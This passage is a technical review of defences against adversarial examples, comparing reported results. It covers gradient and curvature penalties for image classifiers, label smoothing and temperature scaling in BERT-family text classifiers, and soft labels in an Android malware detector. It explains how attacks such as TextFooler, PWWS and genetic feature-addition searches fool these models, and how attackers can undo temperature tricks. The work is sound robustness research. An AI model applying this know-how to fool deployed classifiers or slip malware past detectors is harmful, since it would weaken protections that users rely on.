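The weights shrink towards zero as the network becomes certain, so a network can reduce its loss gradient by becoming overconfident, as distilled networks did. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, give an example from an undefended ImageNet network. A 10-step PGD attack failed on 0.25% of the images. On those images the loss gradient had an average $\ell_1$ norm of 0.030, compared with 3,021 where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0%, so the images with tiny gradients were vulnerable too. A network can't reduce a Jacobian penalty by becoming overconfident, because greater confidence requires larger logits, which usually have larger gradients.

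Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that gradient penalties had either not produced significant robustness on complex datasets or not been tested extensively. JARN trains input gradients to resemble natural images. Its developers claimed 15.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.26%, compared with 44.04% for standard adversarial training.

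### Flat at the image, steep nearby

Suppose that the input is a single number and that $u$ is the attacker's change to it, in units of the perturbation budget, so $u$ lies between −1 and 1. With two classes, the classifier makes a mistake once its loss exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Let the loss be

$$\ell(u) = 0.1 + 4u^2$$

The slope at $u=0$ is zero, so a gradient penalty has nothing to reduce there, and a linear estimate would predict that no change can fool the classifier. But the loss passes 0.69 at $u \approx 0.39$, where its slope is about 3, and reaches 4.1 at the edge of the budget. If the coefficient were 400 instead of 4, the nearest adversarial example would be ten times closer, but the slope at $u=0$ would still be zero.

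Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked out how gradient and curvature combine. Let $g$ be the length of the loss gradient at the image, $\nu$ the largest curvature in any direction, and $c$ the rise in loss needed for a mistake. If the loss is quadratic near the image, they proved, the smallest successful change has an $\ell_2$ length of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{g^2 + 2\nu c}\;-\;g}{\nu}$$

This guaranteed distance falls as the gradient or the curvature grows. When $g$ is zero, it equals $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$. In the example, $c \approx 0.59$ and $\nu = 8$, which gives the 0.39 found above. With a zero gradient, only lower curvature or a lower loss at the image can move the adversarial examples farther away.

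### Penalising curvature

Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance away:

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|_2^2$$

If the loss were linear, the two gradients would be identical. In the example, with $h = 0.5$, the slope changes from 0 to 4, so CURE would penalise this loss but a gradient penalty would not.

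Averaging over random directions $z$ would penalise curvature equally in every direction but need many gradient computations. CURE instead penalises curvature along the gradient, because curvature tends to be high there. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the gradient and the direction of highest curvature averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after training on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

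The step $h$ must be large enough to detect curvature. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The logits of such a network are made of linear pieces whose slopes change abruptly where they meet, so a very small step would usually stay on one piece and find no curvature. Even with a suitable $h$, CURE can miss a loss that stays flat up to the second point and rises beyond it, because it does not search for the point where the loss is highest.

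AutoAttack's developers later tested both of the original CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255:

| Network | CURE, 20-step PGD | CURE, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 33.70% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 41.4% | 38.50% | 45.8% |

AutoAttack removed less than three points from either network. CURE therefore gives real robustness without training on adversarial examples, whereas label smoothing alone did not at this budget. But CURE was four to seven points behind adversarial training under PGD, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues were generous in calling the two comparable.

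### Searching for the worst departure from linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, did search during training. They measured the largest error that a linear prediction of the loss makes anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\,\big|$$

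It follows directly that, for every allowed change $\delta$,

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| \;\le\; |\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

In the one-dimensional example, the gradient term is zero and $\gamma$ is 4, exactly the rise in loss at the edge of the budget. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) penalises both terms:

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x) + \mu\,\big|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|$$

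where $\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}$ is the change at which the linear prediction is most wrong.

Finding $\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}$ takes several gradient steps on the image, so LLR closely resembles adversarial training. But it searches for the largest departure from linearity instead of the highest loss, and Qin and colleagues found that far fewer steps were enough. They trained an ImageNet network five times faster than with adversarial training. However, the bound applies to the true maximum, which a short search may not find.

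The idea came from observing the effects of weak training attacks. When Qin and colleagues trained networks against one or two steps of PGD, $\gamma$ was around 10, compared with around 0.1 for four or more steps. Training against a short attack therefore seems to let the loss surface become curved enough that the attack fails.

They compared four methods on a WideResNet-40-8, with CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. All four networks used softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, a smooth version of ReLU:

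| Training | Ordinary images | 20-step attack | Attack on each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |

LLR did worse than adversarial training under the weak attack but better under the strong one, the reverse of the usual pattern for label smoothing. The LLR network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.84%, almost exactly what Qin and colleagues had measured.

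LLR's advantage over the best alternative is less certain. The original TRADES network had 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack at the almost identical budget of 0.031, but it used a different architecture. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues reported 47% accuracy at 4/255, which was a record at the time but was measured on 1,000 images.

GradAlign, a penalty that takes less compute, compares the direction of the gradient at the image with its direction at a random point within the allowed perturbation. Developers use it in one-step adversarial training, which can suddenly start to protect only against one-step attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw this happen on ImageNet, where one such network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD.

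In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one-step adversarial training with the GradAlign penalty kept 44.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 19.60% at 16/255. One-step training from a random start, without the penalty, kept 43.17% at 8/255 but 0% at 16/255. The penalty prevented this collapse, but N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise and no penalty, did almost as well, with 44.43% and 19.06%.

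### A gradient penalty that nearly matched adversarial training

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the plain gradient penalty on ImageNet, with two changes. They used a transformer with smooth activation functions, and they penalised the $\ell_1$ norm. Apart from a constant that accounts for rescaled pixels, their loss is

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{CE}}\,L(x,y) + \lambda_{\mathrm{GN}}\,\varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\big\|_1$$

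with weights of 0.8 and 1.2. The term $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ is a linear prediction of how far the best attack can raise the loss.

| Training on ImageNet | Ordinary images | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

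The gradient penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at a perturbation size of 4/255, and each batch took 63% as long. The adversarial training baseline used the best published recipe for ImageNet at the time. With a penalty weight of 1.4, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 52.48%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 1.5 points.

Their checks for gradient masking are also reassuring. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks changed the result by 0.02 points, and adding two more attacks changed it by 0.08. The network kept 63.59% accuracy on adversarial examples made against the adversarially trained one, compared with 54% under a direct PGD attack, and its accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew. They ran all these tests themselves, and an independent attempt to break the network would be more convincing.

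The remaining gap looks like the one-dimensional example. At the original images, the two robust networks had almost identical average gradients and curvature. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved 1,000 images towards their adversarial versions, both quantities rose faster in the network trained with the gradient penalty. Adversarial training controls the loss away from the image, while the gradient penalty relies on the network being smooth.

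Combining the gradient penalty with adversarial training, by applying the penalty to adversarial images instead of ordinary ones, gave 56.49%. This was only 0.37 points more than adversarial training alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On CIFAR-10, a smaller network with the gradient penalty kept 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training. That baseline was weak compared with Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18, a similar network that had reached 48.51%. The real gap is therefore probably closer to nine points than to two and a half.

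Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried controlling the gradient's direction instead of its size. They trained the gradient of a likely class's logit to line up with the edges in the image, which gave 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255. They took this as significant evidence that image-like gradients cause robustness. JARN's 0.26% suggests that such gradients are not enough by themselves, as does one of their own variants, which aligned only the gradient's absolute value with the edges. The resulting network achieved this alignment by rapidly flipping the gradient's sign from pixel to pixel, and it was not robust.

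### Smooth activation functions

Why did the same kind of penalty disappoint in earlier work? Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the activation function in a ResNet-50 and trained each version in the same way. GELU and SiLU are both smooth functions shaped roughly like ReLU. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the results were:

| Activation | Gradient penalty, ordinary images | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
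|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 33.40% |

A single unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$ has a slope of $w$ when $wx+b$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A small change in $b$ doesn't change the slope, so the penalty's gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, even if the image is very close to the point where the unit bends. With softplus, the slope is $w\,\sigma(wx+b)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. This slope changes continuously with $b$, so the penalty can affect where the unit bends as well as how steep it is.

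The ReLU network's low accuracy on ordinary images shows that its training had failed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the same penalty weight for all three activations, and a lighter penalty might have suited ReLU better, so the 23-point difference may overstate the benefit of smoothness. They also found that training collapsed even on smooth networks unless they used an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate, which may be another reason for the earlier disappointing results.

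In adversarial training, smooth activations matter less and the evidence conflicts. Replacing ReLU with softplus raised the accuracy of Qin and colleagues' adversarially trained WideResNet-40-8 under their strongest attack from 46.89% to 49.79%, but it lowered that of TRADES from 50.84% to 50.53%. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, cites an argument that SiLU and leaky ReLU improve robustness by making gradients more stable. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found both slightly or clearly worse than ReLU. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks had the following accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

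| Activation | Largest second derivative | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 51.37% |
| Leaky ReLU | infinite | 51.24% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 51.69% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 48.08% |
| Adjustable SiLU | 7 | 54.79% |

The adjustable function is $\phi_\alpha(x) = x/(1+e^{-\alpha x})$, whose largest second derivative is $\alpha/2$. Robustness peaked when this maximum was between 4 and 10, across two architectures, three forms of adversarial training and two datasets. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once, but a gain of three points over GELU is much larger than most measured differences between random seeds.

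Their explanation is harder to accept. They argue that an activation with too little curvature limits what the network can express. However,

$$\phi_\alpha(x) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\phi_1(\alpha x)$$

so a network with ordinary SiLU can compute exactly the same functions if the weights before each activation are $\alpha$ times larger and those after it $\alpha$ times smaller. Changing $\alpha$ can therefore affect only how training proceeds, including which weights it starts from and how strongly weight decay acts on them. The best range of 4 to 10 may apply only to the usual training settings. Yu and colleagues also measured how sharply the loss curves when the weights change, whereas CURE and LLR control how it curves when the pixels change.

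### Maximising the margin

Another approach, proposed by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues in 2018, penalises any image whose estimated distance from the class boundary falls below a chosen minimum. It estimates this distance as the logit gap divided by the gradient gap, the ratio that Shafahi and colleagues used to analyse label smoothing. Differentiating the gradient gap takes too much computation, so Elsayed's method treats it as a constant in each training step.

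Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tested this method and several additions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using VGG-16, an older and simpler network. They compared it with DyART, a more elaborate method that runs the FAB attack to find the nearest boundary point and then computes how the margin changes with the weights. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and the complete AutoAttack gave very different pictures:

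| Training | Ordinary images | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear margin estimate | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| The same, after a period of ordinary training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With an exponential penalty as well | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The initial period of ordinary training and the exponential penalty mainly made one attack fail. Brooks and colleagues conclude that both changes increase robustness, but their AutoAttack results contradict this. They also chose the network in each of these rows for its high accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which favours networks that mask their gradients from that attack.

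The constant denominator is a likely explanation. Scaling up the logits does not change the true ratio. But if the denominator is treated as a constant during training, larger logits appear to widen the margin, so training keeps enlarging them. Larger logits would weaken an attack on the cross-entropy but not AutoAttack's attack on the DLR loss. Measuring the logits, or dividing them by a constant before the attack, would test this.

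DyART's accuracy barely changed between the two tests, but it searches for a boundary point, so it is also related to adversarial training. Brooks and colleagues left out the weight averaging and ten million synthetic images that its developers used, so 33.24% is not the best it can do. They also did not train a VGG-16 with standard adversarial training, so the comparison does not show whether DyART improves on that method.

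### Newer derivative penalties

Some recent work still relies on tests that have given misleading results before. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) penalises derivatives during training and reports a gain of 1.04 ± 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 under 10-step PGD at 8/255. A gain that small could come from chance or from a loss surface that is slightly harder to optimise over in a short attack.

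*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) trains the network along the directions to which it is most sensitive. The method recomputes these directions at every training step without differentiating with respect to the image, which takes about as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps. The paper recommends it for small $\ell_2$ budgets and acknowledges that multi-step adversarial training is substantially better at large ones. As evidence against masking, it reports that transferred adversarial examples work much less well than direct attacks. However, the defences that combined heavy smoothing with one-step training also passed that check, then lost about half their measured accuracy under AutoAttack.

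## Text and malware classifiers, 2023 to 2026

Penalties on input gradients assume that inputs can change gradually, which is true of pixels but not of words. An attacker on a text classifier has to replace a whole word or character, and the new text should still mean the same to a reader. The attack therefore searches a finite list of changes instead of taking gradient steps and projecting back into a budget. A 19-word film review with ten possible synonyms for each word has about $6\times10^{19}$ versions, so a search tries only a tiny fraction of them. As with images, accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

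Most word-substitution attacks use the classifier's confidence as a guide. TextFooler ranks words by influence on the output, then replaces the most influential ones with synonyms until the prediction changes. BAE takes its replacements from a language model trained to fill in blanks. PWWS also ranks words by influence, and DeepWordBug changes single characters. Attacks on malware detectors can work similarly. Many detectors represent a program as a long list of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker can usually add an unused permission without affecting the program, but removing a necessary one may break it.

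### Label smoothing in text classifiers

Yang, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, tested BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, and two smaller relatives, DistilBERT and ALBERT. They trained them on several classification tasks, mostly with smoothing of $\alpha = 0.45$, and attacked up to 1,000 test examples per dataset. Besides TextFooler and BAE, they used two white-box attacks, SemAttack and a gradient-based attack that searches over probabilities for each word. They measured how often an attack changed an initially correct answer. For BERT, smoothing changed the success rates as follows:

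| Dataset | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack | Gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 96.38% → 88.92% | 57.11% → 53.42% | 86.41% → 54.05% | 98.38% → 82.94% |
| Yelp, restaurant reviews | 99.32% → 92.90% | 55.35% → 45.14% | 93.55% → 36.17% | 99.90% → 87.02% |
| AG News, news topics | 88.26% → 77.47% | 74.83% → 62.82% | 52.65% → 30.49% | 98.63% → 68.88% |
| SNLI, sentence pairs | 96.50% → 96.15% | 74.95% → 74.82% | 99.11% → 91.94% | 96.10% → 86.36% |

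Accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed. Increasing $\alpha$ beyond 0.45 did not help further. Goibert and Dohmatob's adversarial label smoothing gave similar results on the two datasets where Yang and colleagues reported it.

Even if these gains are real, the classifiers remain easy to fool. TextFooler's success rates imply that smoothing raised BERT's robust accuracy from 3.3% to 10.2% on SST-2 and from 11.1% to 21.3% on AG News, but only from 3.1% to 3.4% on SNLI. Smoothing also made some results worse, such as BAE's success rate against ALBERT on SST-2, which rose from 60.15% to 65.02%. When BERT was trained on one set of film reviews and tested on another, TextFooler succeeded about 91% of the time with or without smoothing.

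Yang and colleagues did not adapt any of the attacks to label smoothing. They ran TextFooler and BAE with the default settings, except that they relaxed BAE's similarity requirement on AG News. The much larger gains against SemAttack are suspicious. On Yelp, SemAttack was far more effective than BAE against the ordinary classifier but less effective against the smoothed one, even though SemAttack can use the gradients and BAE can't. This doesn't prove gradient masking, because the two attacks allow different word changes. But SemAttack follows Carlini and Wagner in treating the search as an optimisation problem, and smoothing may have weakened it by shrinking the logits, much as a fixed weight on the margin loss probably weakened the attack in Fu and colleagues' tests.

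They also cite as a benefit that smoothed classifiers are less confident on successful adversarial texts. On SST-2 under TextFooler, smoothing reduced this confidence from 78.43% to 63.62%. But with two classes and $\alpha = 0.45$, the training target for the correct class is 77.5%, so smoothing lowers confidence on nearly every text, attacked or not.

### When confidence misleads the search

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that very high or very low confidence can by itself make a text classifier look robust. They divided the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, as in defensive distillation, but only after training. If the logits of a two-class classifier differ by 3, its confidence is 95.3% at $T=1$, almost exactly 100% at $T=0.01$ and about 50.00008% at $T=1{,}000{,}000$. Changing $T$ does not change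 the predicted class, so the same adversarial examples still fool the classifier.

An extreme temperature can, however, hide those examples from an attack. On Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler was 17.82% for an ordinary DeBERTa classifier (a more recent relative of BERT) and 54.35% for the same classifier at a very low temperature. Raina and colleagues explain that most word changes barely alter a confidence close to 100%, so the attacker learns little about which ones help. When they compared how each attack ranked the words of a review for the two versions, the average rank correlation between versions was only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS.

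This explanation is incomplete for two classes, because confidence then rises with the logit gap at any temperature. An attack that only compares confidences should therefore make the same choices at every temperature. It doesn't, probably because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, any gap above about 17 after division by $T$ gives a confidence of exactly 1, so many candidate words tie. The underconfident version has an average confidence of 50.00007%, which leaves only about a dozen representable numbers between it and 50%. That still gives the attacker some information, which may be why underconfidence protected the classifier much less.

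An attacker who can read the logits can undo the effect. Raina and colleagues tried two ways of doing so:

1. **Calibration.** The attacker chooses the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy on a set of labelled, unaltered texts.
2. **Direct search.** The attacker runs an attack at several temperatures and keeps the one that lowers accuracy the most.

In both cases, the attacker computes adversarial texts on the rescaled classifier and then submits them to the original one. The table gives accuracy before and after calibration, except for the underconfident classifier, where the second figure comes from direct search:

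| Classifier | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82% → 17.80% | 20.42% → 20.46% | 20.11% → 20.05% |
| Overconfident, low temperature | 54.35% → 17.82% | 59.29% → 20.45% | 65.60% → 21.64% |
| Underconfident, high temperature | 20.98% → 17.82% | 25.17% → 20.86% | 32.18% → 21.98% |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 47.22% → 18.79% | 53.03% → 21.36% | 59.10% → 21.11% |
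| DDi adversarial training | 56.54% → 18.36% | 61.07% → 23.08% | 66.73% → 22.89% |
| PGD adversarial training, normalised gradients | 58.02% → 17.73% | 64.45% → 25.20% | 67.02% → 25.74% |

Calibration failed on the underconfident classifier because the optimiser did not find a suitable temperature, and average confidence was still about 50%. A tester who relied on calibration alone would have missed part of the illusion of robustness.

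The last three rows are more worrying because nobody had set an extreme temperature. Danskin's descent direction (DDi), a method from computer vision, is meant to improve adversarial training by combining the gradients from several adversarial examples. It also rescales every training gradient to the same length. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to this rescaling, which had the same effect when they added it to ordinary training and to other forms of adversarial training. Rescaling probably gives batches that the classifier already gets right as much influence as difficult ones, so their logit gaps keep growing. Gradient clipping, which shortens only unusually long gradients, did not cause the problem. Without rescaling, calibration barely changed any method's accuracy.

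The DDi classifier kept about 50% accuracy on adversarial texts computed on the ordinary classifier, far above the 18% to 23% it kept after calibration in the table. In contrast, transferred examples exposed most of the weakness in Fu and colleagues' smoothed image classifier. But with TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug, the transferred texts still lowered the DDi classifier's accuracy more than a direct attack without calibration did, which is a standard sign of masking.

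These results don't refute Yang and colleagues. With two classes, smoothing of 0.45 makes training favour a logit gap of only about 1.2, which keeps confidence far from the extremes at which rounding matters. Recalibrating the temperature should therefore hardly change the results of TextFooler or BAE on film reviews. A better test would be a stronger search that tries more combinations of words and doesn't commit early to one ranking, but nobody appears to have published one for these smoothed classifiers.

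### A higher temperature during training

Raina and colleagues also used temperature as a defence. They divided the logits by a high temperature, such as 200, during training. This resembles defensive distillation without the teacher and likewise makes the logits much larger. On Rotten Tomatoes, with normalised gradients in every case, the results were:

| Training temperature | Unaltered text | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
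|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, after calibration | 88.56% | 32.40% | 18.79% | 21.36% | 21.11% |
| 200, before calibration | 87.55% | 38.87% | 56.62% | 61.01% | 67.20% |
| 200, after calibration | 87.55% | 35.83% | 26.83% | 31.49% | 35.18% |

Calibration removed 70% to 80% of the apparent gain under the last three attacks, but 8 to 14 points remained. The standard deviation across three training runs was nearly five points for TextFooler and DeepWordBug, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Combining a high temperature with adversarial training also produced a gain. Under TextFooler, for example, it raised the recalibrated accuracy of PGD adversarial training from 17.73% to 24.55%.

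The benefit was less consistent on other datasets. For paraphrase recognition, a temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 38.83% to 43.92%, but a temperature of 50 lowered it to 31.88%. On AG News, a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under attack from 29.46% to 23.50% with the full dataset, but raised it from 32.33% to 38.33% with only 10,000 training articles. Raina and colleagues could not explain the difference.

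They tentatively attribute the gains to larger logit gaps, which they say put the text farther from the class boundary. Their low-temperature experiment contradicts this, since it enlarged every logit gap without making the classifier more robust. They also suggest that training at a high temperature helps the classifier generalise, which is more plausible, but they did not test it. Some of the remaining gain could come from weaknesses in the attacks, which they ran with default settings apart from the temperature.

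Two later papers make similar claims. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) adds an entropy term to training-time temperature scaling and reports better robustness, especially against TextFooler and the related TextBugger attack. For image classifiers, *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) claims that high training temperatures bring "enormous robustness" against gradient-based untargeted attacks. Such gains are hard to interpret unless the attacker recalibrates, because most of the apparent gain on Rotten Tomatoes was an illusion.

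### Random-forest labels for Android malware

Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, used softened labels to train a detector of malicious Android apps. The detector receives 1,461,078 yes-or-no features for each app, including permissions, network addresses and suspicious function calls. Its label is

$$y_s = (1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda f_s(x)$$

where $y$ is 1 for malware and 0 for a harmless app, and $f_s(x)$ is the probability of malware according to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

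Unlike uniform label smoothing, this gives each app its own target. If $\lambda = 0.2$ and the forest assigns one malicious app a probability of 0.9 and another 0.3, their targets are 0.98 and 0.86, whereas uniform smoothing at $\alpha = 0.2$ would give both 0.9. The method is therefore closer to distillation, with a simpler model as the teacher. The forest wasn't robust. A random forest that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tuned for comparison detected 54.40% of unaltered malware and only 5.28% after an attacker had changed up to 25 features.

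They trained networks that differed only in the labels, and compared them with adversarially trained networks of the same architecture. The last four columns give the share of malware detected:

| Training | False alarms on harmless apps | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.38% | 75.44% | 15.28% | 11.36% | 5.20% |
| Soft labels, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.46% | 77.36% | 20.56% | 14.40% | 5.76% |
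| Soft labels, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 0.78% | 79.28% | 16.40% | 10.56% | 6.56% |
| Adversarial, up to 75 changes | 1.06% | 81.36% | 31.36% | 17.28% | 10.00% |

Light smoothing helped somewhat at 25 and 50 changes. At 100 changes, the network with $\lambda = 0.2$ caught only seven more of the 1,250 malicious apps than the ordinary one. At $\lambda = 0.4$, most of the gain at 25 changes had disappeared, and higher values reduced robustness further. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute this decline to smoothed labels that rely too heavily on the forest relative to the true labels.

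Part of the gain may come from the smoothed networks labelling more apps as malicious, whether or not they are. Without an attack, both networks detected more malware but also raised more false alarms. Setting each network's decision threshold to give the same false-alarm rate would have made the comparison fairer. The adversarially trained network has the same advantage, though its lead at 25 changes is much larger.

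The attack was a genetic algorithm that used only the detector's malware score. It started with sets of changes based on features of harmless apps, favoured the sets that gave the lowest scores, then recombined and mutated them for a fixed number of rounds. Because it chose candidates by comparing scores, the search was largely insensitive to how confident the network was, so softer outputs alone should not stop it. It cut the ordinary network's detection rate by 60 points with 25 changes. But Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues overstated the test's severity by calling it a worst-case scenario, because the attack used no gradients and they did not adapt it to the smoothing. They could have built a white-box attack from their adversarial training procedure, which already used gradients to find the most sensitive features.

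The complete DeepTrust system, which won a 2025 competition, includes a network that uses both adversarial training and soft labels at $\lambda = 0.5$. The system detected 43.28% of malware after 25 changes and 19.92% after 100. These figures don't isolate the effect of the soft labels, because the system also passes apps between two networks according to their scores. This switching is meant to disrupt an attacker's search, so it is especially important to test the system with an adaptive attack. An app evades the system whenever both networks score it below 0.5, so an attacker with access to both could minimise the higher of the two scores.
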